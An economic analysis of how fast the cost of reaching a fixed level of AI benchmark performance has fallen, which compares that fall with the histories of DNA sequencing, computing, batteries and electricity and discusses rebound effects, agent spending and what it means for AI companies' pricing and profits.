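The algorithmic row can't be divided further because Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs, so their data don't show whether a saving came from a smaller model or a shorter answer. The split between the top two rows is also uncertain. If newer chips are as much better at inference as Epoch AI's index suggests, hardware's share would more than double and the algorithmic share would shrink.

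The unattributed part could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 5.8-fold, based on the 90% interval for open-weight models on that exam. Falling profit margins are the obvious candidate explanation. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell faster across all models than for open-weight models alone, by a factor of only 1.2 on science but 2.5 on mathematics. They attribute this difference to competition among closed-model developers, but it could also reflect technical advances that those developers kept to themselves.

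Some of the remainder may reflect differences between the two studies' data. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 5.3-fold fall on GPQA Diamond, even with all models and every cause included. Their data end in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026. The two studies also track different mixes of new and old scores, which can change the average even when chips, algorithms and margins stay the same.

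## The comparison with electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing

The price of AI has fallen faster than the prices of four earlier technologies did over their recorded histories. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has fallen in price four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios compare three measured years of AI with decades of data for the other technologies. In its fastest three years, DNA sequencing fell in price at a rate much closer to AI's.

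### The four older series

The DNA figures come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government body that has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centers it funds. Its main measure, the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome, fell from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. Epoch AI almost certainly used this series, because it gives a ratio of 4.4.

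TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's computing data run from 1940 to 2001 and show costs falling by a factor of hundreds of billions. This matches *The Progress of Computing* (2001), in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of doing a fixed amount of arithmetic by hand, with mechanical calculators and on computers. He found that computing power per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year over the same period.

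The price of batteries per kilowatt-hour of storage fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, according to TechSpot. *Ode to relentless engineering* (Duraisamy, 2026) reports a similar fall for lithium-ion cells, from thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour in the early 1990s to under $100 in 2024.

Roodman and Bye say little about electricity in their summary except that the comparison covers the century up to 1973. The natural unit is the kilowatt-hour. A similar chart, which an investment firm made for BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares the prices of electricity, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT answer. Its electricity prices come from Richard Hirsh's 1989 history of the American power industry, and Epoch AI may have used the same source.

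| | What the series prices | Period | Total fall | Log points per year | AI's rate (2.54) divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | One human-sized genome | 2001–2022 | 180,000-fold | 0.58 | 4.4 |
| Computing | A fixed amount of arithmetic | 1940–2001 | 400 billion-fold | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| Lithium batteries | A kilowatt-hour of storage | 1991–2024 | 100-fold | 0.14 | 18 |
| Electricity | A kilowatt-hour of power | Century to 1973 | About 110-fold | 0.047 | 54 |

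The electricity row works backward from Roodman and Bye's ratio, so it can't serve as a check on it.

### What "18 times faster" means

The ratios compare rates in log points. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so the 100-fold fall for batteries over 33 years is 0.14 log points a year. AI's rate of 2.54 divided by 0.14 gives 18. AI would need less than 22 months to match the fall that took batteries 33 years.

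The cost of a fixed level of AI performance would seem to fall only seven times as fast as the cost of batteries if the declines were compared as percentages (92% a year against 13%), and 11 times as fast if they were compared as multiples (12.7-fold a year against 1.15-fold).

The computing ratio is not very sensitive to the vague figure behind it, because the annual rate depends on the figure's logarithm. "Hundreds of billions" could mean anything from 100 billion to 900 billion. Over 60 years, that range gives 0.42 to 0.46 log points a year, so AI's price has fallen 5.5 to 6.0 times as fast as that of computing.

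Inflation matters more for prices that fall slowly than for those that fall quickly. The DNA prices are in current dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*. Correcting them for 2% inflation a year would lower the DNA ratio only from 4.4 to 4.3. If the electricity prices are also in current dollars, the same correction would lower the electricity ratio from 54 to about 38.

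### The best years of DNA sequencing

Epoch AI describes the fall measured in Roodman's full report as faster than any of the four technologies "ever fell". The ratios don't support so strong a claim, because they compare averages over long periods, which hide short periods of faster decline. The genome data contradict the claim for at least one year.

Until October 2007, NHGRI's centers used Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. From January 2008, the data come from "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments at once. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes the result as a decade of cost reduction in a single year. In NHGRI's table, a genome cost $7.1 million in October 2007, $343,000 a year later and $70,000 the year after that.

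How fast the cost of sequencing fell depends on whether you measure it per genome or per million bases (DNA letters). The new machines read only 75–150 bases at a time, compared with 500–600 for Sanger sequencing. Short fragments are harder to fit together, so NHGRI assumes that the centers must read a genome 30 times over instead of 6. Each genome therefore took five times as much reading, and the factor by which its cost fell was only a fifth of the factor for a million bases.

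| Period | Cost of a genome: fall per year | Cost of a million bases: fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 – October 2008 | 21-fold | 104-fold |
| October 2007 – October 2009 | 10-fold | 23-fold |
| April 2007 – April 2010 | 6.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 2001 – 2022 | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |

In a single year, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by more than AI's average of 12.7-fold. Over three years, the length of Epoch AI's measurements, the cost of AI fell faster, but only 1.35 times as fast in log points, rather than 4.4 times. The three-year rates for AI and raw DNA reading are almost the same.

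This comparison has two limits. The genomes before and after 2008 aren't quite the same product, because the later figures assume that researchers can align the fragments to an existing human genome. That is easier than assembling one from scratch, so the price of an unchanged product fell somewhat less. It is also unfair to compare the best year of one technology with the average year of another. A newly reached AI benchmark score gets about 37-fold cheaper in its first year if the later slowdown is steady. When the fastest periods are compared, the price of AI still fell faster than the cost of a genome, but not faster than the cost of raw DNA reading.

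Computing power per dollar may have briefly grown faster in the 1940s than AI's rate today. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine from 1944, did three additions a second. ENIAC, which used electronic tubes and went into service less than two years later, did 5,000. Even if ENIAC cost two or three times as much, the gain per dollar was several hundred-fold, compared with about 160-fold for two years at AI's rate. But both were one-off machines that nobody could buy, so they are weak evidence for a price trend.

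The cost of a fixed AI score fell about 2,000-fold in three years. That is roughly 20 times the total fall in either the battery or the electricity series, so neither can have fallen as much in any three-year period.

### Kilowatt-hours and light

People buy electricity for light, heat and motion, and how much they get from a kilowatt-hour depends on the appliance. Epoch AI's series tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which is closer to what customers want, so it includes every improvement in turning computation into correct answers. A series of electricity prices leaves out the comparable improvements in appliances, such as bulbs that produce more light per kilowatt-hour.

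Nordhaus measured how much this matters in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), a history of lighting. He estimated the price of a fixed quantity of light from 1800 to 1992, as people moved from candles and oil lamps to gas and then to electric bulbs. He compared it with a conventional price index, which follows the price of each fuel but misses most of the gain when people switch to a better lamp. The conventional index rose three- to fivefold in current dollars, while the price of light fell more than 300-fold. The ratio between the two grew by about 3.6% a year.

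A similar correction lowers the electricity ratio. In Nordhaus's data, Edison's lamp of 1883 gave 2.6 lumens (a unit of light) per watt, and an ordinary bulb around 1970 gave about 12. That gain adds 0.018 log points a year to electricity's 0.047 rate of decline, which lowers the ratio from 54 to about 39. Including fluorescent tubes would lower it further.

Batteries have also improved in ways that a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021) found that cell prices fell 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. When they also accounted for batteries storing more energy in the same space, the fall was 17% a year. Compared with that rate, the cost of AI is falling about 14 times as fast, instead of 18.

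You can also correct the comparison the other way, by treating AI as an input. A token from a particular model is the closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour. Zhu's matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, half the rate for batteries. The index misses the gains from new models, so it understates AI's price decline, but AI's price has fallen faster than that of batteries only if you count what the tokens can do.

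Counting outcomes instead of inputs sometimes makes a decline look slower. In DNA sequencing, a genome is closer to the outcome researchers want, and a million bases is closer to an input. The cost per genome fell more slowly than the cost per million bases because the new machines' output was harder to use. Something similar would happen in AI if cheap models needed more checking than the expensive ones they replaced.

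### Computing's share of AI's fall

Unlike batteries, computing is part of AI, so the two cost declines overlap. By Epoch AI's figures, better chips account for 0.40 log points a year of the fall in the cost of a fixed level of AI performance. Without them, that cost would fall by 2.14 log points a year, still 4.9 times the historical rate for computing.

The remainder includes falling profit margins as well as technical progress. But NHGRI's figures are what sequencing cost the centers, including labor, supplies and the cost of equipment spread over three years, and NHGRI tries to add back large subsidies such as donated machines. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is the nearest AI equivalent. Their estimate on GPQA Diamond is 3.2-fold a year. In log points that is 1.16 a year, which is 2.7 times the rate for computing and twice the rate for DNA sequencing.

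NHGRI's cost of a genome also leaves out expenses such as quality control, project management, computer equipment and most of the analysis that turns fragments into a finished genome. A benchmark price similarly leaves out retries and human review. Both series probably fall faster than the total cost of a useful result.

### Why the comparison is still worth making

These corrections shrink AI's lead but mostly don't remove it. No plausible change of unit or period would reverse the lead over batteries and electricity, short of ignoring improvements in the models altogether. Lower estimates of AI's rate also leave it well ahead. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 5.3-fold fall a year for all models on GPQA Diamond is 2.9 times DNA sequencing's long-run rate and 12 times that of batteries. Only Zhu's market-wide quality-adjusted index, at 0.51 log points a year, puts AI level with computing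 and DNA sequencing.

The old end dates don't seem to favor AI either, though TechSpot is right that data ending in 1973 for electricity and 2001 for computing miss a lot of history. American electricity prices rose after the first oil shock in 1973, so a longer series would probably show a slower fall in price. For computing, the recent rate of 49% a year for AI chips is close to Nordhaus's 55%.

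These are also demanding comparisons. NHGRI plots its sequencing costs against Moore's law because technologies that keep up with it are "widely regarded to be doing exceedingly well". Over two decades, the cost of sequencing a genome fell faster than Moore's law, and the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has so far fallen faster still. But the fall in AI costs has been measured for only three years. It would have to continue at its current pace for almost five years in total to equal the 180,000-fold fall in the cost of a genome, and for more than ten to equal the fall in the cost of computing.

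### Moore's law and Wright's law

Whether AI's price will keep falling this fast depends partly on what drives the decline. Two simple rules that forecasters use for other technologies give different answers.

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Forecasters now apply the name "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by 0.35 log points a year, about a seventh of the rate for AI.

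Under this rule, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance would keep falling at the same rate. A job that costs $1 today would cost a twentieth of a cent in three years. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year for older abilities, it would cost about one cent.

DNA sequencing shows that a three-year trend can mislead. The cost of sequencing a genome fell 287-fold between April 2007 and April 2010, to about $31,500. At that pace it would have reached $110 by April 2013, but NHGRI's figure for that month is $5,826, more than 50 times as much. Sequencing centers had already switched to new machines, and no comparable advance followed.

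Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general form is:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The exponent b determines the saving from each doubling of cumulative output, and a 20% saving corresponds to a b of 0.32. The yearly price fall is b times the yearly growth of cumulative output, both measured in log points. Ziegler and Trancik found the same 20% saving for lithium-ion cells. Their prices fell 0.14 log points a year, which implies that the total battery capacity ever sold doubled about every 19 months.

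There is no public count of all the AI answers ever sold, but the capacity to run AI agents is a rough substitute. Li gives its growth rate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If cumulative output grows equally fast, at 1.53 log points a year, then b is 2.54 ÷ 1.53, or 1.66, and each doubling of cumulative output would cut the price by 68%.

That is far more than the 20% for airplanes and batteries. Part of the reason is that growth in capacity understates growth in output, because models now need less computation for each answer. If the computation needed per answer falls 3.1-fold a year, the number of answers that the chips could produce grows about 14-fold, and the price falls by 48% with each doubling. Even that fall seems too large to attribute to practice in serving models. Research into better models and falling margins must account for much of it, and neither necessarily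 depends on output.

Taken literally, though, Wright's law makes the future price depend on growth. The table uses the 68% figure:

| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Yearly fall in price under Wright's law | Yearly fall in price under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 12.7-fold | 12.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 6.2-fold | 12.7-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.2-fold | 12.7-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 12.7-fold |

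It is hard to tell from past data whether Wright's law or Moore's law is better, because both predict the same steady fall in price when output grows by a steady percentage. Their predictions differ only when that growth rate changes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind, but production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially.

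A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that experience lowers prices, because low prices also raise output. Physics Today (2010) reports that the Joint Genome Institute, a US Department of Energy sequencing center, read 42.8 billion bases in 2008, 256 billion in 2009 and probably 1.1 trillion in 2010. Output rose 26-fold in two years while NHGRI's figure for the cost of sequencing a genome fell 12-fold, which would look like a drop in cost of about 40% for each doubling of output. But the new machines came first and allowed the centers to read more DNA. If AI works the same way, slower growth in use wouldn't by itself slow the fall in price, but a shortage of new ideas for making models cheaper would.

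## Why spending on AI rises while fixed performance gets cheaper

The median researcher at OpenAI used $14 worth of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 worth by mid-August. The investor Tunguz took these figures from a chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and put the increase at 40-fold in under five months. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of a fixed benchmark score falls only about 2.6-fold in that time.

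### What people and companies spend

The heaviest users at OpenAI use far more AI. One in ten people in its research organization uses over $7,000 worth a day at the list prices an outside developer would pay, which is probably more than the computing costs OpenAI. Together, the organization's coding agents (AI programs that write and run software on their own) run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person works.

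Other companies are setting limits. Uber caps each employee at $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The American Bazaar. The median OpenAI researcher would spend that much in two and a half days. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, which cost $1.3 million. That is $2.16 per million tokens, so the bill was high because of volume, not because the model was expensive. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* estimates that 100 agents running nonstop on a large codebase cost $300,000 to $1.3 million a month, or $3,000 to $13,000 per agent, depending on speed.

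Some of the growth in company bills comes from a change in how sellers charge. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that enterprise customers now pay the list price for every token, while a heavy user on a flat $100-a-month plan still gets a very good deal. ITPro also links rising AI costs to the shift to charging by consumption. A company that moves from flat fees to metered billing can pay much more even if its employees do the same work.

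The number of people using AI is growing much more slowly than spending per heavy user. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 52% of American adults used a chatbot weekly in February 2026 and 65% in May, a 1.25-fold increase. Gallup figures in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) show that 15% of US employees used AI daily at work in the second quarter. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, but this is still small next to a 40-fold rise in use per person.

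Later polls will be harder to compare with that doubling because, in October, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) changed its scale for days of use to stop at "5 or more days". The new wording can't have caused the doubling, which Stewart reported the day before that poll began.

Total spending on AI rises as more people use it and as each person uses it more. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate, which excludes subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT.

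AI companies' spending on computing covers training and research as well as serving customers, so it can grow faster or slower than customers' bills. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI.

### How a bill grows while prices fall

Spending is price times quantity, which gives a simple rule:

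change in spending = growth in use ÷ fall in price

If the price falls 13-fold and use grows 20-fold, spending rises about 1.5-fold (20 ÷ 13). If use grows only 5-fold, spending falls by more than 60%.

Epoch AI's price is for a fixed level of performance, so use has to be measured at a fixed level of performance too. Suppose a customer pays a dollar for an answer this year and a dollar for a much better answer next year. If this year's answer would cost 8 cents by then, the second dollar counts under the rule as buying about 13 times as much. Spending can therefore hold steady while prices fall steeply, even if nobody asks more questions.

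### Buyers move to better models

Many customers seem to switch to more capable models as prices fall. Demirer and colleagues studied sales on Microsoft Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The price of models that had been state of the art in 2023 fell about 1,000-fold, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. A 2026 journal version of the work, quoted in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the median capability score of the models people used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

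The pattern continued into 2026. The average token price on OpenRouter fell about 15% in the first quarter, according to the data vendor YipitData, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by an average of 47% per quarter. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-sensitive than most. YipitData found that large companies still preferred frontier models.

Nagle and Yue (2025) found that 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to closed models, which cost six times as much as open ones on average. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so these studies can't show what most buyers do. But if even price-conscious buyers mostly pay for expensive models, a mass switch to cheap ones elsewhere seems unlikely.

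Not every job needs the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people mostly used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens went to models well below the most capable available.

How much hardware a job needs depends heavily on the model. Jason Li estimates for Epoch AI, in work Stewart summarizes, that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent on Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, therefore uses at least 30 times as much capacity.

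### Agents use more tokens per job

A chatbot conversation might begin with a question of 500 tokens. The median request from a coding agent has 96,000 input tokens, gentic.news reports from SemiAnalysis data on 432,000 requests. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, the input costs half a cent for the question and 96 cents for the agent's request, or 9.6 cents if all of it is stored from an earlier request. Even at the discounted rate, the agent's input costs about 19 times as much as the question, and a job with 100 such requests costs almost $10 in input alone.

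Some jobs take much longer. The hardest programs in MirrorCode, a software benchmark, would take a human engineer weeks to months without AI. Stewart reports that a single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and that the model worked for 19 days without human help. Many older software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. The MirrorCode job is far bigger, and a person would charge far more for it too, so the higher cost doesn't mean AI is becoming worse value.

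Agents can quickly come to account for most of a company's AI use. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, generates 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens, and non-technical employees use it for tasks such as data analysis. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

### New uses and the rebound effect

Lower prices also make it worthwhile to use AI for tasks that nobody would have paid for before. A company might have 1,000 contracts, each worth $50 to check, and a million emails, each worth 5 cents to check. At 39 cents per document, it checks only the contracts and spends $390. When the price falls 13-fold to 3 cents, it checks the emails as well and spends about $30,000. Without the emails, its bill would have dropped to $30. How spending responds to a price cut depends on how much work is worth less than the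 old price but more than the new one.

Economists call this kind of response the rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. If they use so much more that total consumption of the resource rises, economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The equivalent for AI spending is a price cut that increases total spending.

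Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If it stays constant over a large price change, then:

growth in use = (fall in price)^elasticity

| Elasticity | Growth in use after a 12.7-fold price fall | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7.3-fold | Down 43% |
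| 1.00 | 12.7-fold | None |
| 1.10 | 16.4-fold | Up 29% |
| 1.55 | 51-fold | Up 4-fold |

Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 from day-to-day differences in what hosts charged for the same model, and concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. Their caution makes sense. When one host cuts its price, some of its new business comes from other hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower, perhaps below 1.

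Lisk (2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates a price elasticity of demand of 0.78 for groups of models from the same provider. Under a different assumption about the size of the potential market, the estimate is 1.10, which would mean that spending rises rather than falls when prices fall.

Neither estimate is much evidence about the long run. A company can switch hosts in a day, but it may need a year to build a product that is viable only at the new price. The long-run elasticity could easily be higher, and nobody has measured it well.

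Growth in spending doesn't prove a rebound either. OpenAI's researchers used far more AI in August than in March. But agents had generally become better at the researchers' tasks between January and July, so use would probably have risen sharply even at constant prices.

A sharp price cut on an unchanged product would be a better test, and OpenAI's 5-fold cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna is a good candidate. For the cut to have raised total spending, Luna's use must have grown more than 5-fold, not counting tokens that customers moved from other models. Checking this would require usage data for both Luna and its rivals, preferably for many months after the cut.

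### The newest models cost more to run

The price of the best available performance has risen while the price of a fixed score has fallen. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason at greater length. The range is rough because it comes from only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks.

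Both trends can hold at once. The table takes the low end of that range, a 3-fold yearly rise for the newest model, and combines it with Epoch AI's average fall for any level already reached:

| | Newest model | Level first reached a year ago | Level first reached two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | | |
| After 1 year | $3.00 | $0.08 | |
| After 2 years | $9.00 | $0.24 | $0.006 |

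After two years, a customer who always buys the newest model pays nine times as much as at the start, while one who is satisfied with the original performance pays less than a cent.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much benchmark progress came from spending more on each run. On GPQA Diamond, record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for price. They improved only 12% faster on software repair and 14% faster on mathematics, so most of the improvement on those two tests didn't depend on higher spending.

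### Ord and Denain on whether the cost lasts

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models, adds a cost that customers pay at every use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This makes the model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning, but in Ord's analysis, most of the gain comes from teaching it to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one early example. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use.

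Ord then compared raising a score through more computation for answering with raising it through more reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation for answering raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because that is about half the gain, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computation. A training chart for o3 fit this pattern, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

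Developers could afford increases of that size only because reinforcement learning started at about 1% of the cost of training. Once it accounts for half the computation, another 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers would soon have to rely mainly on longer reasoning to turn extra computation into better performance.

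Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 and accepted much of this. He agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, more reasoning often seems to use computation more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. He also agreed that new abilities cost a lot per use when they first appear, because harder tasks often need more steps.

Denain disagreed about how long those costs last. Ord had looked at models that were the best available when they came out, which misses how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterward. Denain estimated that the cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, based partly on falling token use on FrontierMath. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, at the 10-fold rate it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

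Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can change those slopes. In one comparison at much smaller scales than o1's, one method gained more than twice as much as another from each 10-fold increase in computation. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the budget.

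*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) compares the hourly cost of AI agents with that of human labor. It uses a chart from METR, an organization that measures AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, though he suspected that the chart overstated OpenAI's prices.

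This method probably makes long tasks look too expensive. The cost on METR's chart is the budget allowed for each task, which has to cover the few very long tasks that raise a model's horizon. Dividing that budget by the horizon, which is shorter than those tasks, inflates the hourly rate. METR's data on individual runs give much lower figures. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was about $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. Successful runs tend to be cheaper than failed ones, but there is still no upward trend when failures are included.

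By February 2026, Ord called the METR result "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He still thought that adding computation would do perhaps half as much for AI progress as it had since 2020. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not contradict his forecast.

Denain has the stronger argument about fixed abilities. Epoch AI's later estimate of a 13-fold decline in cost per year is faster than the rate he relied on. But these declines begin only after a model has reached a given level, so they don't show whether each new level will cost more than the last. The rising cost of record-setting benchmark runs supports Ord on that question.

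Spending also depends on what a new ability is worth to customers. In the discussion with Ord, Ben West pointed out that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case customers could afford costs that rise faster than task length. West asked for evidence on how a model's value grows with its abilities, but nobody in the thread provided any. In Denain's example, a customer who would otherwise pay programmers $200,000 for the web interface has no reason to wait for the $50,000 price to fall, while one who values it at $2,000 has to wait almost a year and a half.

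## Effects on AI companies and software sellers

When the same performance costs a thirteenth as much a year later, the company whose model reached it first has little time to recover its training costs. It recovers them from the gap between what customers pay and what it costs to serve them, and that gap shrinks once another model does the same work for less. In 2026 prices fell quickly, but Anthropic's revenue still grew enormously, and OpenAI's grew fast before it stalled in the autumn.

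### How long a model has to pay for itself

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model. In its first quarter on sale, the model brings in $500 million and costs $200 million to serve, for a gross profit of $300 million. At that rate, the developer would recover the training cost in ten months. The table shows what happens if the price of equal performance falls 47% per quarter and the developer has to match the lower price.

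| After the first quarter | Gross profit per quarter ($ million) | Lifetime total ($ million) | Training cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 300, 300, 300, 300… | No limit | After 10 months |
| Price falls | 300, 65, then losses | 365 | Never |
| Price falls, use grows to keep revenue constant | 300, 123, then losses | 423 | Never |
| Price and serving cost fall together | 300, 159, 84, 45… | 638 | Never |
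| Price and serving cost fall together, use grows to keep revenue constant | 300, 300, 300, 300… | No limit | After 10 months |

In the second and third rows, the developer withdraws the model after two quarters because every further answer would lose money. Extra use keeps revenue up but helps little, because the answers soon cost more to serve than they bring in.

In the fourth row, lifetime gross profit is about 2.1 times the first quarter's (1 divided by 0.47). The developer would therefore have to earn at least 47% of its training cost in the first three months to ever recover it. The result is the same if the price stays constant, as it usually does for closed models, and the developer loses 47% of its remaining business each quarter.

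The closest real example is GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from August 7 to December 11, 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products in those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, while research and development in the four months before the launch had cost some $5 billion. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as the flagship to recover the research and development spending.

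GPT-5 lost its lead because better models appeared. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Rapid improvement and falling costs both shorten the time a model has to earn back what was spent on it, but in this case the cause was mainly improvement. The estimate is also unfavorable to GPT-5, since some of the research it counts will help later models, and 40–50% of the computing for inference went to users who pay nothing. Press reports put the cost of serving paying users in 2025 at $4.5 billion, against revenue of $13.1 billion, which would be a gross margin of about 66% on those users.

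Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can lose money even when its models are profitable, because it is already paying for the next, much larger model while the current one earns money. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that his example assumes each model earns twice its training cost, and that open-source rivals shorten the time a model can command a premium. On the assumptions in the fourth row, a model would need a gross profit of $940 million in its first quarter to earn back twice the $1 billion.

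### Pricing power in 2026

In press coverage of Epoch AI's study, TechSpot expected developers to find it harder to keep their pricing power. Martindale (2026) argued in *The price of AI is crashing* that vendor loyalty and subscriptions make less sense for buyers when prices drop this fast.

A buyer who commits for a year to today's price for a fixed level of performance pays about twice as much as one who switches to the cheapest equivalent every quarter. The seller would have to offer a discount of about 51% to make the commitment worthwhile. This calculation doesn't apply to a subscription that includes new models as they come out, because the customer isn't stuck with last year's performance.

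AI companies have come under pressure to lower subscription prices. In June 2026 Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and OpenAI considered cutting its prices too, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Meta launched its first paid plans the same month, starting at $7.99.

The prices that businesses pay for tokens fell too. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two indexes of the average price per million tokens. The index from Silicon Data, which tracks AI prices, fell 54% between late May and October, to less than $1. The index from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, covers what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell 48% from its peak in late February. These declines equal yearly falls of roughly 6- to 7-fold and just under 3-fold, respectively. Both are measured from a peak, so they overstate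 how fast prices are falling.

Only part of this decline reflects weaker pricing power. Some customers moved to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no seller changes a price. Long agent sessions also lower it, because stored input is billed at a discount. But sellers did cut prices too, including OpenAI in July and Anthropic in August.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell 38% from August 1 to early September, to 48 cents per million tokens, while the average price they paid Anthropic fell 22%, to 90 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year. Its customers may buy a more expensive mix of models, but such a lasting premium is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens have become a commodity.

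Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, does support Martindale's point about loyalty. He told Phillips that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move to another provider when a new model comes out. Here too, providers are competing on quality at least as much as on price.

### Are open-weight models a threat?

Tabarrok draws a more favorable conclusion for the leading companies from the same study. He argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Open-weight models are usually seen as a threat because one that is a few months behind the best will do most of what customers need for a fraction of the price. But those customers have no reason to leave OpenAI if it sells a small model that does the same work just as cheaply.

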